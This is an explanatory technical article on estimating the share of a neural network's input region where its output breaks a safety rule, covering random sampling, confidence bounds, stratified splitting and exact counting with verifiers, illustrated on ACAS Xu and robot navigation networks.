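# Estimating the unsafe fraction of a neural network's input space by sampling and splitting

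## The unsafe fraction and how it is defined

The unsafe fraction of a neural network is the share of a given input region, measured by volume, on which the network's output breaks a given rule. A fraction of 0.02 means that the output breaks the rule on 2% of the region. Researchers in neural network verification, the field of proving statements about what a trained network can output, also call the unsafe fraction the violation rate. The safe rate is one minus the unsafe fraction.

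The input variables usually vary continuously, so nobody can test every input. One way to estimate the unsafe fraction is to draw inputs at random and count the failures. Another is to cut the region into boxes (a box is one interval for each input variable), keep cutting until each box is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and add up the volumes of the unsafe boxes. Several methods combine the two. When cutting, the choice of variable and value affects the accuracy of the estimate, the number of boxes and the running time.

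### Networks and safety properties

A feed-forward network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list, working layer by layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer i as

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i).

Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights W_i, adds a vector of constants B_i, and replaces every negative result with zero. The last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The output layer usually omits it so that outputs can be negative. In a toy network from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), the input (1, 0) produces the weighted sums (5, −1), ReLU changes these to (5, 0), and the output layer then produces −5.

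A ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. It divides the input region into polyhedra, and on each one the output is a linear function of the input. The border between safe and unsafe inputs is therefore normally made of flat pieces, whose angles depend on the weights. Much of the trouble with box methods arises because boxes, whose sides are parallel to the axes, don't match these angles.

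A safety property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by laser range sensors and scores three actions: forward, left and right. The region contains sensor readings close to those for an obstacle directly ahead. The condition is that forward must not get the top score, written as max(left, right) > forward. Many papers instead write a condition that describes the bad output, so the answer "satisfiable" (SAT) means a violation exists.

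Conditions can involve several outputs and several clauses, but one construction reduces them all to the sign of a single number. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, start from a single linear inequality on the outputs, c·y > b. They add one more output node with weights c and constant −b. The new node computes c·y − b, which is positive exactly when the inequality holds. For an AND of several inequalities they take the minimum of the corresponding nodes, and for an OR the maximum. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and the minimum is a maximum with the signs flipped, the extended network is still a ReLU network. The robot's condition becomes

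g = max(left, right) − forward.

From here on, g(x) stands for this one number at input x, with x safe if g(x) ≥ 0 and unsafe if g(x) < 0. Bunel and colleagues point out that the rewriting does not make verification easier. It does let a single procedure handle a property with many clauses. Papers differ on whether g = 0 counts as safe. Usually the points with g = 0 have no volume, so the choice does not affect the fraction. But a ReLU network can output exactly zero on a whole region of inputs, and then the choice changes the fraction.

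### From a yes-or-no answer to a volume

A standard verifier takes a network and a property and returns either a proof that no input in the region violates the property or a counterexample, which is an input that does. It returns a counterexample whether the network fails in one tiny corner of the region or on half of it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for wanting more than a yes-or-no answer in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. A single counterexample doesn't show how much unsafe volume surrounds it or whether there are other unsafe areas elsewhere.

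The unsafe fraction fills the gap. For an input region X it is

unsafe fraction = volume of {x in X : g(x) < 0} ÷ volume of X.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* defines the unsafe fraction as the number of unsafe grid points divided by the total number of grid points, on a grid as fine as the machine's number format allows. With two decimal places, the unit square holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points, and the toy network above violates its property (output at least 0) on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%. *Enumerating Safe Regions* works with continuous inputs and treats the count as a proxy for volume.

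A simpler function will serve as the running example. Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = x1 + x2 − 0.5,

unsafe when y is negative. On the unit square this is a ReLU network with one hidden node, because x1 + x2 is never negative there and ReLU leaves it alone. The unsafe set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Its area is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the unsafe fraction is 12.5% and the safe rate 87.5%. The long side of the triangle is a diagonal. Any box that the diagonal passes through contains both safe and unsafe points, and no finite set of boxes has a diagonal edge, so cutting can approach 0.125 but never finish.

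Volume gives every input in the region the same weight. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, treat the general problem, in which inputs follow some probability distribution. Measuring by volume is the special case where that distribution is uniform, and the unsafe fraction is the probability of a failure only in that case. In the running example, a system whose inputs both stay below 0.25 always fails and one whose inputs both stay above 0.25 never fails, yet the unsafe fraction is 12.5% for both.

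### What the fraction is for

The counting paper lists several uses for the unsafe fraction. The most direct is ranking networks that all violate a property somewhere, so that a developer can pick the one that violates it least. A developer can also track the fraction during training and try to reduce it. If the developer also knows where the violations lie, they can add those inputs to the training data or build a shield, which blocks the network's unsafe action when such an input arrives.

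Ranking requires only one number per network, which plain random sampling can supply. A shield needs the unsafe regions themselves, in a form that a program can check quickly, so a list of boxes is much more useful than a percentage. Marzari points out in the doctoral thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* that large or fragmented unsafe regions are hard to analyze during deployment when time is short, so a compact description is useful in itself. This is one reason the number of boxes matters as well as the accuracy of the total.

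### The test networks

Most published numbers on these methods come from three families of networks.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and developers explored replacing the table with neural networks that take less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 5_7 covers the case in which the last advisory was "strong right" and 60 seconds remain. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to either side. The action with the lowest score is recommended.

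Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and two of them recur in work on the unsafe fraction:

- Property φ2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder. The distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's at most 60, while the two angles are unrestricted. The score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five, which would make it the worst action.
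- Property φ3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing in, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest, which would make it the recommended action.

In terms of the single output g, φ2 depends on whether the highest of the other four scores exceeds the score for "clear of conflict", and φ3 depends on whether the "clear of conflict" score exceeds the lowest of the other four.

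Katz and colleagues found that φ3 holds on all 42 networks they tested, so its unsafe fraction on those networks is zero and any method that reports another value is wrong. φ2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. A verifier returns the same result for all 35, but their unsafe fractions differ. With a million random inputs per network, the enumeration paper estimated safe rates from 99.85% (network 4_9) down to 97.2% (network 5_7) among the failing networks it tested, which makes the unsafe fraction of 5_7 nearly twenty times that of 4_9.

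Those violations may not be dangerous. Katz and colleagues report that the φ2 failures were later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The unsafe fraction measures how often a network breaks the rule as written, so even a precise estimate is of little use if the rule is badly chosen.

The second family is a set of seven small random networks with two, five or ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a rule that the single output must be positive. Their names give the number of inputs and an identifier, as in Model_2_56, and the identifier is close to the percentage of unsafe inputs. The two-input models are small enough for an exact count, which makes them the best check on an estimate, but even their published exact values can differ slightly. For Model_2_56, the counting paper gives an exact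 unsafe fraction of 55.22%, while the enumeration paper gives an exact safe rate of 44.46%, which implies an unsafe fraction of 55.54%. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between methods on these models should therefore not be given much weight.

The third family consists of robot navigation networks with 22 inputs and five possible actions, trained by reinforcement learning to reach a goal without a map. The property specifies a risky situation, such as an obstacle in front, and an action that the robot must not choose then.

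| Networks | Inputs | Hidden layers | Unsafe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 2, 5 or 10 | 2 layers of 32 nodes | 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% for the two-input models (exact count) |
| ACAS Xu, φ2 | 5 | 6 layers of 50 nodes | 0.15% to 2.8% on the failing networks tested (sampling) |
| ACAS Xu, φ3 | 5 | 6 layers of 50 nodes | 0 on all 42 networks tested (proof) |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 2 layers of 64 nodes | 0%, 32.4% and 44.1% for three models (sampling) |

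### Sound bounds and statistical guarantees

An estimate of the unsafe fraction is of little use unless we know how wrong it could be. Boetius and colleagues divide the methods into sound ones, whose results hold with certainty, and "probably sound" ones, whose results hold with a probability fixed in advance.

In the running example, we can get sound bounds by cutting the unit square into a 4 × 4 grid of equal boxes. The box at the origin is wholly unsafe (apart from a single corner point, which has no area), thirteen boxes are wholly safe, and the diagonal runs through the remaining two. The unsafe fraction must therefore lie between 1/16 (0.0625) and 3/16 (0.1875). On an 8 × 8 grid, six boxes are unsafe and four are unresolved, so the bounds tighten to 0.09375 and 0.15625. These bounds hold with certainty, but they require a proof for each resolved box that g keeps the same sign throughout.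 Here it is enough to check two corners of each box, because y rises with both inputs. For a network with hundreds of ReLUs, the proof takes substantial computation, and exact counting is hard even in theory.

A statistical guarantee is based on random samples. Suppose someone draws 20 uniform random points from the same square, finds all of them safe, and declares the whole square safe. Each point misses the triangle with probability 0.875, so all 20 miss it with probability 0.875^20, or about 7%. With 50 points, the chance of this mistake drops to about 0.13%. A guarantee with confidence 1 − δ means that the procedure produces a false statement with probability at most δ. This probability is over the random choice of samples, since the network and its true unsafe fraction are fixed. The statement from any single run is either true or false, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which.

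Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk applications, and it is hard to disagree when there is time to compute them. But computing them can be slow. The 2026 survey reprints a comparison on a small collision-avoidance task, VCAS, in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe set. ε-ProVe, a method that samples points in each box, took 0.65 seconds to recover 90.48% of it, with an error of 0.02%. The faster, partial result is probably more useful to someone comparing dozens of networks during training.

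Certainty also depends on the software. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier in floating-point arithmetic for speed and state that this does not guarantee soundness. They found that 35 networks violate φ2, whereas the counting paper puts the number at 34. It also reports that a newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved the property on two networks, 3_3 and 4_2, whereas Katz and colleagues had proved it on only one. The discrepancy may come from rounding or from a small difference in how the two groups encoded the property.

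## Uniform sampling without splitting

The simplest way to estimate the unsafe fraction p is to draw n inputs uniformly at random from the property's region, run the network on each, and count the k inputs with g(x) < 0. The Monte Carlo estimate is

p̂ = k/n.

Each draw fails with probability p, so p̂ equals p on average, whatever the shape of the unsafe set. Score a draw 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The variance of one score is p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between p̂ and p, is therefore

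√(p(1 − p)/n).

For large n, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

In the ε-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues used runs of one million samples as the reference for networks too large for an exact count. On ACAS Xu network 2_1 with property φ2, 99.25% of the samples in a 0.6-second run were safe, so the estimated unsafe fraction is 0.75%. Its standard error is √(0.0075 × 0.9925 / 1,000,000), or 0.0086 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.02 points. On the navigation network MN_3, 55.93% of the samples in a 0.4-second run were safe, so the estimate is 44.07%. The margin is wider, at about ±0.1 points, because the estimate is close to one half, where p(1 − p) peaks.

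The first margin is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the unsafe fraction, at 2.3% against 0.2% for MN_3. Rarer failures need more samples for the same relative precision. Estimating p to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 384(1 − p)/p samples. That is about 51,000 for network 2_1, but 384 million for a network that fails on one input in a million.

### Intervals that hold for any number of samples

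The margin of 1.96 standard errors uses a normal approximation and substitutes p̂ for the unknown p. Both steps are inaccurate when failures are few. If 20 random points from the running example all turn out safe, the formula gives an unsafe fraction of 0% with a margin of zero, although the true value is 12.5%. Two other intervals are valid for every n and p.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error:

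Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For a million samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.136 percentage points. The inequality does not depend on p, so the margin has to cover the worst case, where p is near one half. This widens the interval only slightly for MN_3, but for network 2_1 the interval is eight times as wide as necessary, and narrowing it to ±0.017 percentage points would take 64 times as many samples. The inequality is mainly useful for planning, because it gives the required sample size, n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), before sampling begins.

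The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of k. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have that probability (with k = 0, the lower end is zero). For the roughly 7,500 failures of network 2_1, the interval runs from 0.733% to 0.767%, almost the same as the normal interval. For zero failures in 20 samples, it runs from 0% to 16.8%, which does contain 12.5%. It takes very little computation, so it is probably the best default for reporting a result.

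### Why the number of inputs does not matter

None of these formulas contains d, the number of input dimensions. The network and the property reduce each sample to a single 0 or 1, so for a given number of samples, the spread of the average depends only on the probability of a 1. *Independent Monte Carlo*, an online textbook chapter, makes the same point for averages of any function. The run on MN_3, which has 22 inputs, was faster than the run on network 2_1, which has five. Running time depends on how long the network takes to evaluate, and MN_3 has fewer layers.

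By contrast, even a grid that cuts each of 22 inputs in half only once has 2^22 (about 4.2 million) boxes, so a million samples would leave most of them empty.

When d is large, a region can take up a tiny fraction of the volume and still include a wide range of values for every input. A box that takes up three millionths of the volume spans about 8% of each input's range when there are five inputs, but 56% when there are 22.

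### What the samples leave out

A million-sample run on network 2_1 returns about 7,500 failing inputs, but it doesn't give the boundaries of the unsafe areas or certify that the space between two safe samples is safe. Finding regions takes longer. ε-ProVe, which returns them as boxes, needed 26.9 seconds on the same network.

Nor can sampling prove that there are no failures. Suppose all n samples are safe. If the unsafe fraction is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

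(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If n samples contain no failures, the unsafe fraction is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n.

Marzari and colleagues report a safe rate of 100% for ACAS Xu network 3_3 on φ2 and for the navigation network MN_2. With a million samples, the rule bounds the unsafe fraction of each by 0.0003%. The verifier VeriNet proved that no violation exists in either case. The difference between "at most 0.0003%" and "none" may not matter when ranking networks, but an adversary or an unusual operating condition can make inputs from a tiny unsafe region occur often. In *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, Converse, Filieri and colleagues raise the related concern that statistical methods may underestimate the impact of low-probability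 inputs.

### How splitting reduces the sampling error

Splitting can make a sampled estimate more accurate even if nobody needs the boxes themselves. The technique is stratified sampling. Cut the region into boxes, let w_j be box j's share of the volume and p_j its own unsafe fraction, and draw n_j samples in it. Since p = Σ w_j p_j, the natural estimate is

p̂ = Σ w_j p̂_j.

The boxes' samples are independent, so their variances add:

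Var(p̂) = Σ w_j² p_j(1 − p_j)/n_j.

Suppose first that each box gets samples in proportion to its volume, n_j = w_j n. The variance becomes (1/n) Σ w_j p_j(1 − p_j). To compare this with plain sampling, use the identity Σ w_j p_j² = p² + Σ w_j(p_j − p)², which gives

Σ w_j p_j(1 − p_j) = p(1 − p) − Σ w_j(p_j − p)².

The first term on the right is the variance of plain sampling, before dividing by n. The second is the reduction in variance from splitting, which is never negative. It is large when the boxes' unsafe fractions are far from the overall fraction, so a useful cut separates a mostly unsafe part from a mostly safe part. A cut that leaves the same unsafe fraction on both sides does not reduce the variance.

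The lecture notes *Variance reduction* use a Lagrange multiplier to show that the variance is lowest when n_j is proportional to w_j σ_j, rather than to w_j alone as in proportional allocation. Here σ_j = √(p_j(1 − p_j)) is the standard deviation of one score in box j. The variance is then (Σ w_j σ_j)²/n. A wholly safe or wholly unsafe box has σ_j = 0 and needs no samples.

In the running example, the variance without splitting is 0.125 × 0.875/n, or 0.109/n. If we cut the square into four quarter-squares, the triangle fills half of the one at the origin, and the other three are safe. Allocating samples in proportion to area gives a variance of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5/n = 0.0625/n. If all samples go to the quarter-square at the origin, the variance falls to (0.25 × 0.5)²/n = 0.0156/n, a seventh of the original, so 1,000 samples give the same variance as 7,000 without splitting.

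Other cuts of the same square do less well:

| Cuts | Boxes | Variance × n, proportional samples | Variance × n, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| x1 at 0.25 | 2 | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| x1 at 0.5 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| x1 at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 4 | 0.086 | 0.041 |
| x1 and x2 at 0.5 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |

Splitting the square into four vertical strips is much worse than splitting it into four quarter-squares, because the failures depend on both inputs and the strips divide only one of them. If each part gets samples in proportion to its size, cutting x1 at 0.25 is slightly better than cutting it at 0.5, because the unsafe fractions of the two parts differ more. If samples can be concentrated in one part, 0.5 is clearly better, because one half of the square is then wholly safe.

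A box can be given no samples, as in the last column, only if something other than sampling has shown that it is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. In the running example, checking one corner of each quarter-square is enough, but a trained network requires a proof. Without one, a developer who stops sampling a box after seeing a few safe samples may miss failures and so get an estimate that is too low.

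Splitting also brings back the dependence on d. *Careful Sample Placement*, a section of an online textbook on computer graphics, notes that full stratification with S intervals in each of d dimensions needs S^d samples. With 22 inputs, cutting every dimension even once is impractical, so the method has to choose which dimensions to cut.

### Boxes and samples in program analysis

The combination of boxes and stratified sampling entered program analysis with a tool called qCORAL. Borges, Filieri and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Solution Space Quantification for Probabilistic Software Analysis*, wanted the probability that a program reaches some event, such as a failed assertion, when its inputs are random. Their method has three steps:

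1. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and collects, for each path to the event, the conditions that an input must meet to follow it. No input can follow two paths, so the paths' probabilities add.
2. For each path, a solver called RealPaver returns boxes that together contain every input meeting the conditions. Outside the boxes the probability is exactly zero, with no sampling error.
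3. The tool samples inside each box and combines the results with the stratified formula.

The boxes in step 2 are sound but can be loose, meaning they may contain inputs that don't meet the conditions. Sampling corrects for this, so the solver can stop early. In the experiments, the solver had two seconds per query and returned at most ten boxes.

Borges and colleagues illustrate the gain on a triangle that covers a quarter of a square. With 10,000 samples, plain sampling estimated the fraction at 0.2577, and taking 2,500 samples in each of four boxes gave 0.2494. They report variances of 0.19131 and 0.00586, but neither is divided by the number of samples. Dividing the first by 10,000 and the second by 2,500 gives about an eightfold reduction in variance, rather than the 33-fold reduction the reported figures suggest.

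How much the boxes help depends heavily on the shape of the target set. For a cube aligned with the axes, the solver returned the cube itself, and the error was zero at any sample size. Results varied on air traffic control software. With a limit of 1,000 samples, stratification cut the standard deviation for the Conflict module from 0.01691 to 0.00027, while the time rose from 0.44 to 1.53 seconds. Plain sampling would need nearly 4,000 times as many samples to match that precision. Stratification didn't help for the Turn Logic module, where the standard deviation rose from 0.01338 to 0.01462.

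Stratified sampling can have a higher variance than plain sampling when every box gets the same number of samples. Borges and colleagues write that it cannot be worse, which is true when the number of samples in each box is proportional to its volume, but their formula assumes equal numbers. In the running example, cutting at x1 = 0.9 and putting half of the samples in each part raises the variance from 0.109/n to 0.194/n, because half of the samples go to a thin strip that contains no failures.

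qCORAL has a further shortcut. If two groups of variables never appear in the same condition, the tool estimates each group separately, multiplies the probabilities and stores the results for reuse. With 100,000 samples on an Apollo lunar autopilot program, this cut the time from 1,583 to 625 seconds and also reduced the error. It is unlikely to carry over to neural networks, whose first layer normally mixes all the inputs.

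### When uniform sampling measures the wrong thing

Uniform sampling estimates the unsafe fraction by volume, which can be far from the probability of failure in use. *Iterative Distribution-Aware Sampling for Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, a 2015 follow-up by Borges, Filieri and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft flap controller that fails if wind pushes the flap past its limit. Wind effects range from −15 to 15 and follow a bell curve centered on zero. The unsafe fraction by volume is 16.7%, but the program fails 0.04% of the time in weak wind (standard deviation 2) and 8.43% of the time in strong wind (standard deviation 7.25).

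When the distribution is known, the correction is to weight each box by its probability instead of its volume, and to sample inside it from the same distribution cut off at the box's edges. The 2015 method does this for each input separately. It also works in rounds, sending new samples to the parts of the problem that contribute most to the remaining error. This is a practical substitute for the optimal allocation when the σ_j are unknown in advance. Inputs that vary together are harder to handle, because the probability of a box is no longer a product of one-dimensional probabilities. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) identifies this as a limit of qCORAL's approach and instead uses importance sampling, which draws more samples where they matter and reweights them afterwards.

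Sometimes the distribution isn't known at all. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next as a memory of past steps. They fix the current observation, for example an obstacle directly ahead, and ask what share of possible hidden states would lead the network to pick a bad action. Uniform sampling includes many hidden states that no real history could produce.

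Their method, RNN-ProVe, does not split anything. It records pairs of environment states and hidden states during training and uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state is reachable. It then draws candidate hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and runs the network on them:

p̂ = bad actions among the accepted hidden states ÷ number of accepted hidden states.

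The error margin has three parts, ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver. The first is the classifier's measured error rate, the second covers the sampling error in that rate, and the third covers the sampling error in p̂. Hoeffding's inequality gives the required number of accepted hidden states, N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver)/(2ε_ver²), and the same formula with ε_clf and δ_clf gives the number of examples needed to check the classifier. For a total margin of 5% at 99.9% confidence and a measured classifier error of 1%, splitting the remaining margin and δ equally gives ε_clf = ε_ver = 2% and δ_clf = δ_ver = 0.0005. Both sample sizes are then ln(4000)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 10,400.

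Marzari and Marchesini tested navigation networks on grids with obstacles, using a million candidates per run. Their baseline was an exact but slow volume computation.

| Grid | Baseline | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe, margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% (223 s) | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% (1,051 s) | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 points |

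RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. On the smallest grid, the estimate from uniform sampling was too high by a factor of 17, even though its 99% Hoeffding margin was only 0.16 points. Uniform sampling precisely measured the share over all hidden states, but most of those states cannot occur. It also ranked the first two networks in the wrong order, which is worse than a constant bias for a developer who wants to pick the safer one.

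The evidence for RNN-ProVe is strongest on the 4 × 4 grid, where the baseline used an exact test of which hidden states are reachable. On the 8 × 8 grid the baseline used the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement supports the sampling but can't reveal a mistake in the classifier. On the 16 × 16 grid the margin is more than three times the estimate, so the result amounts to an upper bound of 3.4%.

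The margin may also be too small, because it adds the classifier's error rate directly to the error in p̂. RNN-ProVe kept only about 13% of the candidates on the 4 × 4 grid. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all candidates and most of its mistakes are false acceptances, nearly 8% of the accepted hidden states could be unreachable. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their results depend on the classifier's accuracy and on how many of the reachable hidden states were visited during training.

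## Counting by repeated splitting with a verifier

Unlike random sampling, a verifier can prove that every input in a box is safe, or that every input in it is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues use such proofs to compute the unsafe fraction exactly. They also propose a faster randomized method, CountingProVe, whose bounds on the fraction hold with a chosen probability.

### Halving boxes until each one is settled

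The exact method starts with the property's whole input region as a single box and works as follows:

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains an unsafe input. If it doesn't, the whole box is safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, ask whether the box contains a safe input. If it doesn't, the whole box is unsafe and its full volume goes into the count.
3. If the box contains both kinds of input, cut it into two equal halves and repeat the procedure on each half.

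Once every box is settled, dividing the count by the region's volume gives the unsafe fraction. Any complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches a definite answer, will work. An incomplete verifier can make the count too high. On a grid, the splitting must end because a box with a single grid point cannot contain both safe and unsafe inputs. With continuous inputs, the splitting would never end if the border between safe and unsafe inputs were slanted.

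The counting paper illustrates the method on its toy network. With the weights that Marzari and colleagues print in their figure, the network computes

y = 3 ReLU(3x2 − x1) − ReLU(5x1 − x2),

and the property requires y ≥ 0 for inputs between 0 and 1. The verifier finds an unsafe input, such as (1, 0) with output −5, and a safe one, such as (0, 1) with output 9, so the method cuts the square at x1 = 0.5. Both halves again contain both kinds of input. Cutting each half at x2 = 0.5 gives four quarter-squares, and only the one with small x1 and large x2 is wholly safe. By this stage the method has called the verifier 13 times and settled a quarter of the square.

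The published count of 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points (87.7%) doesn't match the printed weights. Solving the ReLUs piece by piece shows that y is negative exactly when x2 < 0.8x1, a region that covers 40% of the square and contains 4,080 of the grid points. The published count leaves 1,250 safe points, or 25 × 50, the size of a single box. The figure is probably a schematic tree with one safe box, and the 87.7% should not serve as a test case for other methods.

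The amount of computation the method needs depends mainly on the border between safe and unsafe inputs. In the running example (y = x1 + x2 − 0.5), halving each input k times leaves 2^(k−1) unresolved boxes, all along the diagonal border. Six halvings of each input leave 32 boxes, which cover 0.8% of the square. With d inputs, the border is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, and the number of unresolved boxes grows roughly as 2^(k(d−1)). For five inputs and six halvings of each, that is about 17 million boxes.

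Where the method cuts also matters. Suppose the unsafe set is x1 < 0.3. One cut at x1 = 0.3 would resolve both sides. Repeated halving cuts x1 at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, and after ten cuts one unresolved box remains, covering less than 0.1% of the space. If the method alternates between x1 and x2, each cut of x2 doubles the number of unresolved boxes without resolving anything, so there are 1,024 after ten cuts of each input. A poor choice of dimension can therefore add far more work than a poor choice of cutting point.

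### Why exact counting is hard in the worst case

Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-complete, so under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no way of choosing cuts will make it fast on every network. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a fast procedure can check any single solution. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and researchers don't expect any #P-complete problem to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

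The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula made of clauses with three terms each. Counting the satisfying assignments is a standard #P-complete problem. The proof uses a construction by Katz and colleagues that turns any such formula into a network. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and three small pieces of network do the logic:

- NOT is 1 − x.
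- OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise.
- AND adds up the outputs of the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with four variables and three clauses:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

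Each clause rules out two of the 16 assignments, and no assignment breaks two clauses, so ten assignments satisfy the formula. The network outputs 3 on exactly those ten inputs. If the property forbids an output of 3, the number of violations equals the number of satisfying assignments. A fast method for counting violations could therefore be used to count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula quickly.

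This argument assumes that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and the counting paper makes that assumption openly. Real inputs can cheat: three inputs of 1/3 also make the OR output 1, though they correspond to no assignment. Katz and colleagues added a piece of network meant to reject such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange show that it doesn't work. For a small tolerance ε, it should accept only inputs within ε of 0 or 1, yet it also accepts 2ε. They replace it with

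ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The repair restores the match between violations and assignments, but the violations are then isolated points with no volume. The proof is therefore about counting points on a grid and does not directly cover the unsafe fraction as a share of volume.

Marzari later weakens the theorem in the thesis, calling the problem #P-hard instead of #P-complete. Completeness also requires that the problem belong to #P, and the original appendix contains no argument for this. Membership looks easy to prove on a fixed grid, because one run of the network checks any given point.

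Counting can be hard even for a network with one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) encodes a truth assignment to n variables as a single number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. A deep network with three neurons per layer can read the digits one at a time and check the clauses. Counting the zeros of such a network over the 2^n encoded inputs is #P-complete. Whether it stays that hard over all real inputs between 0 and 1 is an open question. Such a network has only one dimension to split, so the difficulty comes from how often a deep network can switch between safe and unsafe along a line.

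These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier, and only experiments can show how much.

### What exact counting costs in practice

Marzari and colleagues ran the exact method with BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier of Bunel and colleagues. It took 196 to 234 minutes on each of the three random networks with two inputs. On every network with five or ten inputs, including the ACAS Xu networks, it reached the 24-hour time limit without a result.

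Checking whether a region contains any violation is much faster than counting. On the whole input region of φ2, the verifier α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds to find a violation on three ACAS Xu networks, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others had none. The check can stop as soon as it finds a violation, whereas a count has to settle every box.

ProVe is a tool built for this. It grew out of work on robot controllers, where *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) introduced the violation rate. ProVe replaces the two verifier queries with one computation of bounds. It passes the input intervals through the network layer by layer to get an interval that must contain the output. If that interval is entirely on the safe side, the box is safe; if it is entirely on the unsafe side, the box is unsafe; otherwise ProVe splits the box.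 *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the tool as sound and ε-complete, meaning complete up to a chosen precision.

Plain interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds because it ignores that nodes share the same inputs. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden nodes that both equal x, and an output equal to the difference of the nodes plus 0.3. The true output is always 0.3, but interval arithmetic gives −0.7 to 1.3. Halving the input range gives −0.2 to 0.8 for each part, and halving again gives 0.05 to 0.55, which is entirely positive. The tool therefore uses four boxes, although exact bounds would need only one.

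Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, address this with ProVe_SLR, which makes two changes to ProVe:

- It carries linear expressions in the inputs through the network, so that the two copies of x in the example cancel. A ReLU breaks the linearity when its input z can be negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the tool bounds ReLU(z) from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and from below by the line uz/(u − l), which preserves most of the dependence on the inputs. The technique is called symbolic linear relaxation, hence SLR.
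- It checks all the boxes at one level of the tree in parallel on a graphics processor. The price is memory, because each node now needs a coefficient for every input.

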